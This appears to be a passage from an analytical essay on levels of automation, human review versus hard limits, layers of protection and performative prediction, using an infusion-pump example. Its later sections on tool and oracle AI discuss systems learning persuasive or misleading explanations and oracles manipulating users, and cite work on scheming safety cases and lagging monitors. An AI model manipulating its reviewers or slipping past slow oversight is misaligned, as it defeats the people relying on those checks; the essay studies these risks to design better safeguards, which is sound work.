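Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, question the evidence for the lumberjack effect. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Of the other four, one found that airline pilots did better with more automation while it worked, two found no difference, and one found that routine performance got worse. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found no effect. They conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work.

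That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that there is no effect. The pooled analysis recorded a tie whenever a difference was not statistically significant, and a small experiment with expensive professionals can easily miss a real effect. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Varying the operating procedures across four degrees of automation made no measurable difference to routine performance or workload, and situation awareness improved as automation rose.

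In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. The objection has some force. The results that Jamieson and Skraaning first gave for their nuclear experiment include nothing on manual performance after a breakdown. And if more automation did not improve routine performance, the experiment cannot show whether larger improvements lead to larger losses when automation fails. Still, the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes mainly from studies of students.

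David Kaber of North Carolina State University takes a position between the two camps. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the complaints he considers, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and don't address the right design question. Kaber still wants to refine the levels because they are useful and designers have nothing better. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) thinks that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning remain unconvinced because, in their view, the idea has not produced reliable predictions in some 65 years.

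They also report that practitioners have tried levels and given them up. Several airlines wrote policies that ranked cockpit automation in a fixed order, but dropped the ranking after finding that pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer on and off in combinations that no single ranking fits. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

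Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who design robots to work alongside people, make the more basic objection that a ladder implies the person gives up whatever the machine gains. In joint work, they argue, the two depend on each other, and a more capable robot may need more coordination with its human partner. They want designers to ask what each party must be able to see, predict and direct in the other. For the infusion pump, designers would ask whether the nurse can see that a sensor has failed, which the pump's level of automation does not specify.

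Much of this dispute is about whether a designer who knows the level of automation can predict how well people will perform. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The ten levels are still useful as a rough description of who decides, but even a perfect description of who decides would leave out what the decision can do.

### The same level with a different actuator

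One simple program opens a roof vent when a greenhouse gets too warm, then messages the grower. Another opens the spillway gates when a reservoir gets too full, then messages the dam's operator. Neither program needs machine learning, and both are at level 7 with identical profiles across the four functions. If a sensor fails, the first may ruin a crop of tomatoes while the second may flood a town, and this difference comes entirely from the size, reach and reversibility of what the actuator does.

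A system at a lower level of automation can do more harm in the worst case than one at a higher level. An infusion model whose pump can deliver 90 millilitres an hour, but only after a nurse presses "confirm", is at level 5. The same model acting alone through a pump with a mechanical stop at 12 millilitres an hour is at level 7 or above. In the first system, a tired nurse can confirm a fatal rate, which the second system's pump cannot deliver. The level can also stay the same when a system is given more power to act. When Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, the level of automation did not change because the pilot's part in the decision was the same.

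The levels of driving automation have this gap too. SAE International, an engineering association, defines six. At level 0 the human does all the sustained driving. At level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4 the driver no longer has to take over within those conditions, and at level 5 the car is not limited to set conditions. Kaber would give the person more to do at level 3 than SAE does, but that change also concerns roles.

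A 3-tonne shuttle that runs at 20 kilometres an hour and a 40-tonne lorry that runs at 80 can both be at level 4, because neither needs a driver to take over. But the lorry has about 213 times as much kinetic energy (13.3 times the mass, multiplied by 16 because kinetic energy rises with the square of the speed).

Jamieson and Skraaning note that SAE's 2016 edition also excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance from its scheme. This makes sense for a scale of sustained driving, since these systems step in only briefly. But automatic emergency braking is a clear case of direct control, because it can brake hard at motorway speed without anyone's approval. A regulator who used the levels to find software with authority over a car's brakes would miss emergency braking.

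### Recent scales for AI agents

Scales for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, still mostly focus on roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. Some of the names are misleading. The agent contacts a level 4 "approver" only when it meets an obstacle or an action that specifically needs permission. An agent that suggests actions and executes none until the user approves belongs at level 1.

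The same level name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's levels with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues. "Consultant" describes the AI at level 2 of the earlier scale, but the user at level 3 of Feng's.

Unlike many users of levels, Feng and colleagues leave out the actuator on purpose. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and environment, and illustrate all five levels with one agent that has the same tools throughout. They use "agency" for the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency but low autonomy. They see agency and autonomy as separate levers for governing agents, which is sensible,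 but it means that a level of autonomy doesn't measure how dangerous an agent is.

They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers. If a certificate listed only the level, a buyer could not tell from it whether the agent was connected to a calculator or to a bank's payment system.

Other schemes are meant to supply the missing information. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect the code that connects a model to its tools and score both impact and oversight, though they count both as attributes of autonomy. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt Feng's five levels and add twelve factors, each scored from 1 to 3. These include action authority (from read-only or advisory up to full power to execute transactions), blast radius (from one user to a whole enterprise or the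 public) and reversibility.

These are much closer to the components of actuator authority, but Liu and colleagues combine them in a way that loses information. A single score of 3 puts a system in the highest of three risk tiers, and so does level 5 autonomy. They also compute an average, but it never changes the outcome, because if every score is 1 the average is 1, and any higher score already raises the tier by itself. The rule prevents low scores from offsetting a serious risk, but the tier then reflects only the highest score. For example, regulated data scores 3, and a patient's medical records are usually regulated. An infusion model that reads them would therefore be in the top tier whether it displayed a number at one bed or ran every pump in a national chain of hospitals.

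## Does withholding direct control limit the worst case?

Levels of automation describe who makes a decision. Many people also treat that division of work as a safeguard, because a bad output should do less damage if a person decides what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an early version of the underlying distinction, between tool AI and agent AI. As *Tools versus agents* summarises it, both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, but the tool explains the action to a person, while the agent carries it out. Since the calculation is the same, any difference in safety has to come from the person.

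*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends the same separation for very capable systems, but adds that the separation works only if someone enforces it and reviewers can judge the system's proposed actions. The paper also warns that well-meaning users can still act on unreliable advice.

### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Advice changes nothing until a person acts on it.
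2. The person will refuse harmful advice often enough.
3. The organisation leaves the person free to refuse.
4. Direct control would add harm that advice does not.

The argument that withholding direct control limits the worst case rests on several assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold. A published forecast can change what people do even if nobody treats it as advice, although it seems true by definition that advice changes nothing until someone acts. Experimenters can measure how often people refuse harmful advice. An organisation can take away the freedom to refuse without forbidding anything, for example by making nurses write an explanation whenever they depart from the pump rate a model recommends. If nurses already type in every number they see, connecting the model to the pump may add very little harm.

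*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. The overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and share the aims of the oversight. Understanding and self-control help a person refuse bad advice, but the organisation has to give them the power to intervene.

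Even if all four premises are true, they support a weaker conclusion than people tend to draw. "Often enough" is a claim about frequency, so it can show that severe harm will be rare, but not that the worst harm will be smaller. The worst harm would be smaller only if the person refused the worst advice every time.

### What a reviewer changes and what a hard limit changes

Let A be the set of actions that an actuator can carry out, and H(a) the harm that action a would do. Under direct control, the worst case is the largest of these harms:

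worst case = max H(a), for a in A

If the system outputs a with probability p(a), the expected harm per output is

Σ p(a) × H(a)

With a reviewer who accepts a with probability q(a), this becomes

Σ p(a) × q(a) × H(a)

If refusing an output does no harm itself, the reviewer can only lower the expected harm, because q(a) is never more than 1. But the worst case stays the same as long as q(a) is above zero for the most harmful action. So the nurse who catches nine in ten bad rates doesn't change the pump's worst case.

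A reviewer who refused the worst action every time would reduce the worst-case harm, but no trial can show that a reviewer is that reliable. A nurse who approves 1% of lethal orders has about a 5% chance of refusing all 300 lethal orders in a test, and people are probably more alert in a test than on a night shift.

A hard limit removes actions from the set. With a mechanical stop at 12 millilitres an hour, the pump can carry out only the smaller set A′, which contains rates from 0 to 12:

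worst case = max H(a), for a in A′

This is lower than before if the stop rules out all of the most harmful rates, and it doesn't depend on p(a).

Hard limits suit narrow systems particularly well. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that designers in narrow domains can often define strict limits and enforce them in software. One of their examples is fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for a human to supervise. The designer has to describe every situation in which the limit must apply, which is feasible for a pump but not for a system with an open-ended range of actions.

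A single gate can combine a reviewer with a hard limit. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate for software agents that blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, approves everything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The forbidden list removes actions from A, and the low-risk list sets q(a) to 1. q(a) depends on a person's judgement only for the remaining actions. The low-risk list is meant to reduce "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests approve them by reflex. But if someone puts a dangerous action on that list by mistake, the gate approves it every time.

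*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how AI agents handle risk, counts any action behind a mandatory confirmation dialog as having "full oversight". That fairly describes the opportunity to refuse, but it leaves out q(a).

When harm builds up over many small actions, even a careless reviewer can lower the maximum by slowing the actions down. A program that sends 100 payments a second can make 360,000 in an hour. If a clerk takes ten seconds to approve each one, only 360 go out. Even if the clerk approves every fraudulent payment, the hour's losses are held to a thousandth of what they could have been. In the earlier bound on total change, the clerk's delay increases τ, the shortest time between steps. This protection disappears if the software lets the clerk approve payments in batches.

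In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve System economists writing in a personal capacity, are more skeptical of review. They adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses, multiplying the probability that an AI agent takes a harmful action by the action's severity and its "blast radius". They prove that neither detection nor reversibility can replace prevention when harm is irreversible. However, the proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That assumption fits a stop button pressed too late, but under gated execution a nurse can withhold approval before the drug flows. A more realistic assumption for gated execution is that the reviewer intercepts the action some of the time. Prevention is then still the only way to lower the worst case, but review does lower the expected harm.

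### What counts as a limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes a similar distinction for chemical plants. Owners of certain plants must analyse a worst-case release and a more likely one. One owner asked about a chlorine scrubber meant to keep any release from reaching a toxic level off the site. According to EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios*, the owner may count the scrubber in the more likely scenario if it would survive the event that caused the release, but may not count it in the worst case.

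Only passive measures count as lowering the worst case. EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* limits these to those that work without human, mechanical or other energy input, such as dikes and containment walls, and excludes valves and sprinklers. By this test, a syringe that holds only 50 millilitres lowers the infusion pump's worst case, but the nurse does not, and neither does a program that refuses the rate of 90, because the program needs electricity.

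EPA does let one kind of human rule lower the worst-case quantity. Under *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*, an owner with a policy of keeping a vessel half full may base the worst case on that smaller quantity. EPA allowed this partly because such policies had proved reliable, although workers could still break them.

The exception is sensible because hardly any limit would pass a completely strict test. Software can crash and a mechanical stop can snap, so a hard limit also has some probability of letting the worst action through. The advantage of a hard limit over a reviewer is that engineers can test it separately from the model, and a plausible-looking error is no more likely to get past it than an absurd one.

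### One million recommendations

Suppose 100 of a system's million recommendations are dangerous. Ninety would each cause a minor injury, scored 1 as before, and ten would each cause a death, scored 1,000. One reviewer catches 90% of both kinds. Another catches 95% of those that would cause a minor injury but only 20% of those that would cause a death, because the deadly ones look plausible.

| Safeguard | Ordinary errors that get through | Severe errors that get through | Total expected harm | Worst single harm |
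|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10,090 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 90% of all errors | 9 | 1 | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer who catches 95% of ordinary and 20% of severe errors | 4.5 | 8 | 8,004.5 | 1,000 |
| Hard limit that blocks every severe error | 90 | 0 | 90 | 1 |

The two reviewers catch 90% and 87.5% of the dangerous recommendations. The first catches 90% of every kind, which cuts the expected harm by 90%, while the second cuts it by only 21%. An auditor who tested them both by planting obvious errors would choose the second reviewer, who prevents less harm.

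Neither reviewer is likely to prevent every death. If misses are independent, the better reviewer has a 35% chance of stopping all ten severe errors. A reviewer would have to catch 99.9% of severe errors to have a 99% chance of stopping all ten.

The hard limit does best in this example even though it stops only 10 of the 100 errors, but the example gives it an unrealistic advantage by having it block exactly the right ones. A reviewer can easily notice a recommendation of ten times the usual dose, and a limit can easily block it. But a normal dose of a drug the patient is allergic to looks like any other order, and a table of maximum doses would let it through.

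The volume of work makes high catch rates harder to achieve. At 30 seconds each, a million recommendations would take one person more than 8,300 hours, or over four working years, to review. The reviewer would see 960 in an eight-hour shift and come across a severe error about once in 104 shifts. Bainbridge thought people were bad at watching for such rare events. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a related objection to relying on human oversight, which is that AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review.

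### Advice reaches as far as the recipient's authority

Under gated execution, the reviewer can only approve or refuse what the system proposes, so the set of possible actions is no larger than under direct control. Chiodo and colleagues use the theory of computation to describe this case, modelling the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult. They call the arrangement "trivial monitoring" if the human can stop the machine but cannot otherwise change its result. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is an example, but one that offers several routes is not, because the driver's choice between them affects the result.

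An advisory system has no actuator, so the harm it can cause depends on what its recipient is able to do. *Tools want to become agents* imagines a tool AI that looks for the best plan within its controller's resources, including energy, money and social power. A bad plan can draw on the same resources. The worst case for advice is therefore

worst case = max H(a), for a in R

where R is the set of actions that the recipient has the power to take and might take on the system's advice.

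The worst case for a program that only gives advice can be worse than the worst case for one that directly controls something small. A program that controls a garden tap with a flow of 10 litres a minute can waste 14,400 litres in a day and ruin a lawn. A program that forecasts the paths of hurricanes controls nothing, but a governor may use its forecast to decide whether to order a million people to leave their homes. If the forecast is wrong and the governor believes it, thousands of people could die.

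The infusion model's reach could grow in the same way. Its advice on a bedside screen affects one patient. But if a committee uses the model to write the dosing protocol for a chain of hospitals, one mistake could affect thousands of patients, even if the model isn't connected to any pumps.

The program does not change the worst order a governor could give, but it can make a disastrous order likely when it would otherwise have been very unlikely. The harm is then partly an effect of the program's output, even though the governor could have made the same mistake without it. Anyone who assesses an advisory system therefore needs to know who reads its advice and what that person can do.

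Advice is still usually less dangerous than direct control over the same decision, which is the only fair comparison. A governor who receives a forecast can ask for a second one, refuse to act on the first, or change the order if the storm changes course.

### How process engineers credit a human check

Chemical engineers routinely use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to quantify how much a human check reduces risk. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed and the vapour exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry and regulators after the accident, explained how to apply LOPA to such tanks in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

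The engineer starts with how often something goes wrong, then multiplies by the probability that each layer of protection fails. In one of the guide's examples, someone does a task once a week with a 1% chance of a particular mistake, which makes 0.52 mistakes a year. If an operator's response to an alarm fails one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred, the accident happens 0.52 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00052 times a year, or about once in 1,900 years. If that rate is above the target, the engineer adds protection.

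A layer counts only if it is effective, independent and auditable. To be effective, it has to detect the danger, determine what to do, and act in time, all without help from another layer. An alarm alone is not a layer, because an operator has to respond and a valve or pump has to work. In the simplest form of LOPA, an independent layer shares no component with any other layer or with the original fault, and an operator counts as a component. A layer is auditable if the company can keep checking that it works, for example through emergency exercises.

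The guide lets engineers credit an ordinary alarm and the operator's response together with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means a failure probability of 0.1. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, considers that probability typical of a well-designed system and says that exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might lower it to 0.01 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* requires a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction to treat the alarm and operator as a safety instrumented system, the class of equipment that includes automatic emergency shut-offs.

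Even the tenfold credit applies only if the company has written down the correct response and operators practise it. Somebody must always be available, the alarm must stand out from others, and there must be time to notice it, diagnose the problem, plan a response and act before the process passes the point of no return. According to the guide, operators may also fail more often in an emergency. The figure of 0.1 is a limit on what engineers may claim, not a measured catch rate.

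HSE sometimes refuses the credit. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives three cases: the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, uses a valve or pump that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. Colin Chambers, an HSE laboratory engineer who helped develop the guide's LOPA advice, adds that it is hard to show that an operator's tasks are independent.

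The nurse in the infusion example could easily fall into two of these cases. If the sensor fails, a nurse who relies on it for the patient's blood pressure sees the same false value and can only judge whether the rate looks unusual. Most nurses also have other patients, which limits their time for checking. A nurse who had time to measure the pressure with a separate cuff would better deserve the credit.

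The tenfold figure for alarms doesn't transfer directly to recommendations. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, but a bad recommendation looks like a good one, so the reviewer has to find the fault before responding to it. On the other hand, a gated action doesn't happen unless the reviewer approves it, whereas the tank overflows if the operator does nothing after an alarm.

### Checks that fail together

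Multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards is valid only if they fail independently, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes in proposing layers of protection against unlawful acts by AI systems. Otherwise, the error can be large. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) describes a hypothetical researcher who identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that identifies 70%. If their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. But if the assistant misses every hazard that the researcher misses, 20% still get through, the same as without the assistant.

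The key measure of an AI system's reviewer is the probability that they will accept an output *if it is wrong*. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time when working alone may do much worse on the cases that fool the system, especially if the reviewer and the system work from the same faulty data.

The fuel-storage guide grades a second person's check by how much it depends on the first person's work. When dependence is complete, there is no good reason to expect the checker to notice a mistake the first person missed. When dependence is low, the checker is sufficiently separate from the first person and the check is meant to expose errors. If the company cannot justify a claim that checking reduces risk, the guide says it should not claim any reduction. The guide also warns that people may take less care when they know someone will check their work.

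A nurse who sees only the recommended rate depends almost completely on the AI that produced it. A second AI checker may not help much either if it uses the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents that share a model does not remove the risk of a common failure. Under a comparable US Department of Energy (2015) rule for nuclear facilities, engineers may count the ordinary control system as only one layer of protection, however many safety loops are involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes dividing safeguards among different mechanisms, models and organisations, which should make shared failures less likely but cannot rule them out.

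Safeguards can also lose their independence after installation. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a hypothetical AI company whose staff use a coding agent. They found that ordinary variation in how people work could gradually erode this independence, and that delays could make a sound intervention useless. They questioned whether monitoring that lags by 30 minutes is fast enough for an agent that acts quickly. A hospital that relies on its nurses to catch nine bad rates in ten would therefore have to keep testing them with errors, including severe and plausible ones.

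## Predictions that change outcomes and advice nobody can check

Leaving a person to decide whether to act on advice protects people only if that person can recognise harmful advice and refuse it. Sometimes people respond sensibly to a prediction, but their response does harm and the prediction then turns out to be correct. In other cases, every proposal needs a reviewer's approval, but the reviewer cannot tell good proposals from bad ones.

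### Predictions that alter what they predict

Some predictions influence the outcomes they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls these predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because a model rates the applicant as risky. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so a default becomes more likely. Traffic forecasts are also performative because they change where people drive, as are crime forecasts because they change where police patrol.

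Machine learning usually assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, the distribution depends on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once people act on that model's predictions. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that θ* itself produces:

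θ* = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ*)

Loss is a measure of prediction error. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model.

Suppose a bank lends to one type of customer, and its model predicts a single default rate, p. The bank charges more when p is higher, and the actual default rate is 6% + 0.4 × p. The first model is trained on loans the bank made before it used any forecasts, so it predicts 6%. When the bank sets its charges using that prediction, 8.4% of customers default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 8.4%, and 9.36% default. The next two predictions are 9.36% and 9.74%, and later ones approach 10%, the point at which the prediction equals the default rate it produces.

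Retraining doesn't always settle. If the multiplier were 1.2 instead of 0.4, the predictions would run 6%, 13.2%, 21.8% and so on, until the model predicted that everyone would default. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. With squared error, β and γ are equal in the bank example, so the multiplier has to be below 1. Some predictions have no stable point. If a forecast of a traffic jam sends every driver elsewhere and a forecast of a clear road brings them all back, a retrained model alternates between the two forecasts forever.

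A stable model can do harm even when its predictions match the outcomes. The bank predicts that 10% of its customers will default, and 10% do, but only 6% would have defaulted if it had ignored the forecasts. The forecasts therefore cause four defaults per hundred customers, and a loan officer who compared the predictions with the outcomes would find nothing to correct.

A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the smallest error. A model that predicted 0% would be wrong, since 6% would default, but its mean squared error would be 0.06, against 0.09 at the stable point, because fewer defaults make the outcomes easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable models are close to the best achievable ones when the loss is well behaved and the model affects the data only weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example where those conditions don't hold, and methods for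 finding stable points end at the model with the highest average loss on the data that result from using it.

Much of the technical work still aims at stability. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes stability as the first algorithmic goal in managing performative predictions, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms reaches it. Stability helps an engineer who wants a model to stop drifting, but it does nothing for the four extra borrowers.

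Even an arbitrary prediction can become more accurate as people adapt to it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose to take one box or two while an AI predicted their choice. When the AI predicted two boxes in every round, its accuracy rose because participants took two boxes more often. Someone who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the AI was learning. When the AI always predicted one box, participants' choices stayed about the same.

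### An accurate model that harms patients

Doctors use outcome prediction models to help decide whom to treat. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical case based on realistic medical assumptions. A hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

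An invented example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in the first group but doubles it in the second. The usual measure of a model's discrimination is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half.

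| | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors out of 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 70% | 40% | 550 | 0.65 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 70% | 20% | 450 | 0.75 |

A hundred more patients die within six months, yet the model's score improves because the two groups now differ more and are easier to tell apart. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects were not extreme.

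A rising AUC isn't in itself a sign of harm. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and now treated only the patients with a good prognosis, a higher AUC would mean that those patients were doing better. A falling AUC can also reflect a benefit. If doctors give effective heart medication to everyone a model rates as high-risk, those patients have fewer heart attacks and the model's AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

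Calibration, which compares predicted with actual rates, is also a poor guide. The cancer model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and 20% did, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after deployment only if it changed no treatment decisions, or changed them only where treatment makes no difference, so every useful model fails the check too. If the hospital then retrained the model, the new one would predict 20%, the hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% would survive, making the harmful policy performatively stable.

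These proofs cover a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat everyone alike. The problem extends beyond that setting, because untreated patients leave no record of how they would have done with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that rules out ECMO (oxygenating the blood with a machine outside the body) for anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This reduces the bias but leaves less data to learn from.

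Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend measuring patients' outcomes directly. In a cluster randomised trial, a hospital would give the model to a random selection of caregivers, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They point out that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, a measure that would miss the radiotherapy case.

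The cancer model has no authority over the radiotherapy machine, and a doctor makes every decision. A careful doctor who checked the model's prediction would find it accurate. But to choose a treatment, the doctor needs to know what would happen to the patient with and without it, and nobody trained the model to predict that.

### Proposals a reviewer cannot evaluate

Even an attentive expert has little to go on when checking some kinds of advice. A nurse who knows the drug can see that 90 millilitres an hour is too much, but a chemist usually can't tell from the structure of a new molecule whether it will damage the liver. An engineer can't tell by looking over a chip layout with millions of components whether it will overheat, and a manager reading a roster for 400 nurses can't tell whether a much better one exists. This problem is separate from people accepting wrong advice that they could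 have checked.

The reviewer can judge only the system's record. If its last 200 molecules were harmless, approving the next one is reasonable, but the same reasoning would justify approving every later one, including a toxic one. In the earlier notation, q(a), the probability that the reviewer accepts action a, no longer depends on how harmful a is. A chemist who approves half the molecules at random halves both the harm and the benefit, and the approved molecules are as dangerous on average as before.

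Independent testing can make acceptance depend on the proposal again. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed molecules are toxic, and a laboratory test catches 90% of the toxic ones while wrongly rejecting 10% of the harmless ones. Of the 884 molecules that pass, 2 are toxic. The test has reduced the toxic share from 2% to about 0.2%, although the chemist still doesn't understand any of the molecules.

How well testing can check an AI's advice depends on the problem. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that some answers are hard to find but easy to check, and that people can verify a random sample of the rest, though this takes more resources. A short program can confirm that a roster never puts a nurse on two wards at once. It cannot confirm that the roster is the best possible, but a mediocre roster does little harm. Sampling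 offers weaker protection, because testing a tenth of the molecules a system suggests gives an estimate of how often it errs but leaves the rest unchecked.

A test also covers only what somebody thought to test. A liver assay, for example, does not detect damage to the heart. And if engineers check a chip layout with the same simulator they used to train the layout system, any mistake in the simulator affects both the layout and the check.

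Some proposals can be judged only by comparison with an alternative. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an AI that picks the most promising research project from a list. If a funder pays for only that project and it does fairly well, nobody knows whether another would have done better. They suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and scoring the AI on the difference in results. This costs twice as much, and it tests the AI's choice only after the funder has spent the money.

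### Tool AI and its critics

The older debate about advisory AI mostly concerned hypothetical systems far more capable than humans, but several of its arguments apply to narrow ones. Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a charity working on AI risk for neglecting tool AI. His main example was a narrow system, Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again.

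Karnofsky gave other arguments besides the driver's right to refuse. Google Maps may misinterpret a question, but it has no goal that misleading the driver would advance. A tool can also display the alternatives and the expected intermediate results for its user to examine. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate calculating the best action from executing it. If so, they can leave out the execution and keep most of the benefit.

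Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that the explanation is the hard part. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, so somebody has to write a rule for what to show the user. A rule that rewards satisfying explanations may produce misleading ones. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people could not verify for themselves that the protein would fold as predicted. Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice, since drivers do not approve each change in their car's fuel mixture.

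The protein example applies fully to narrow systems. Misleading explanations are a less obvious risk, because an infusion model has no picture of the nurse's mind and no wish to deceive, but a system can still learn to be persuasive if its training rewards advice that people accept. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) explains how to avoid this by optimising for results on condition that the advice is accepted. Suppose treatment plan A would do 10 units of good if a doctor followed it, but doctors accept such plans only half the time, while plan B would do 7 units and doctors accept it 90% of the time. A system optimised simply for results recommends B, because 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. It would score higher still if it made A sound safer than it is. A system optimised for results on condition that the doctor accepts recommends A, and gains nothing by exaggerating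 its safety.

This is a good answer to manipulation, although Drexler expects competition to favour appealing advice anyway if developers measure success by demand. But it doesn't help the chemist evaluate the molecule, and it doesn't help the bank's four extra borrowers.

### Restricting what an answer can do

Other researchers studied "oracles", AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke later proposed two oracle designs, assuming that the oracle would manipulate its users if that served its goals.

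In the first design, the system occasionally, at random, hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was published, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have earned and 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to predict 6. When investors saw that forecast, the company earned 7.8. The only forecast that would have come true after publication was 10.5.

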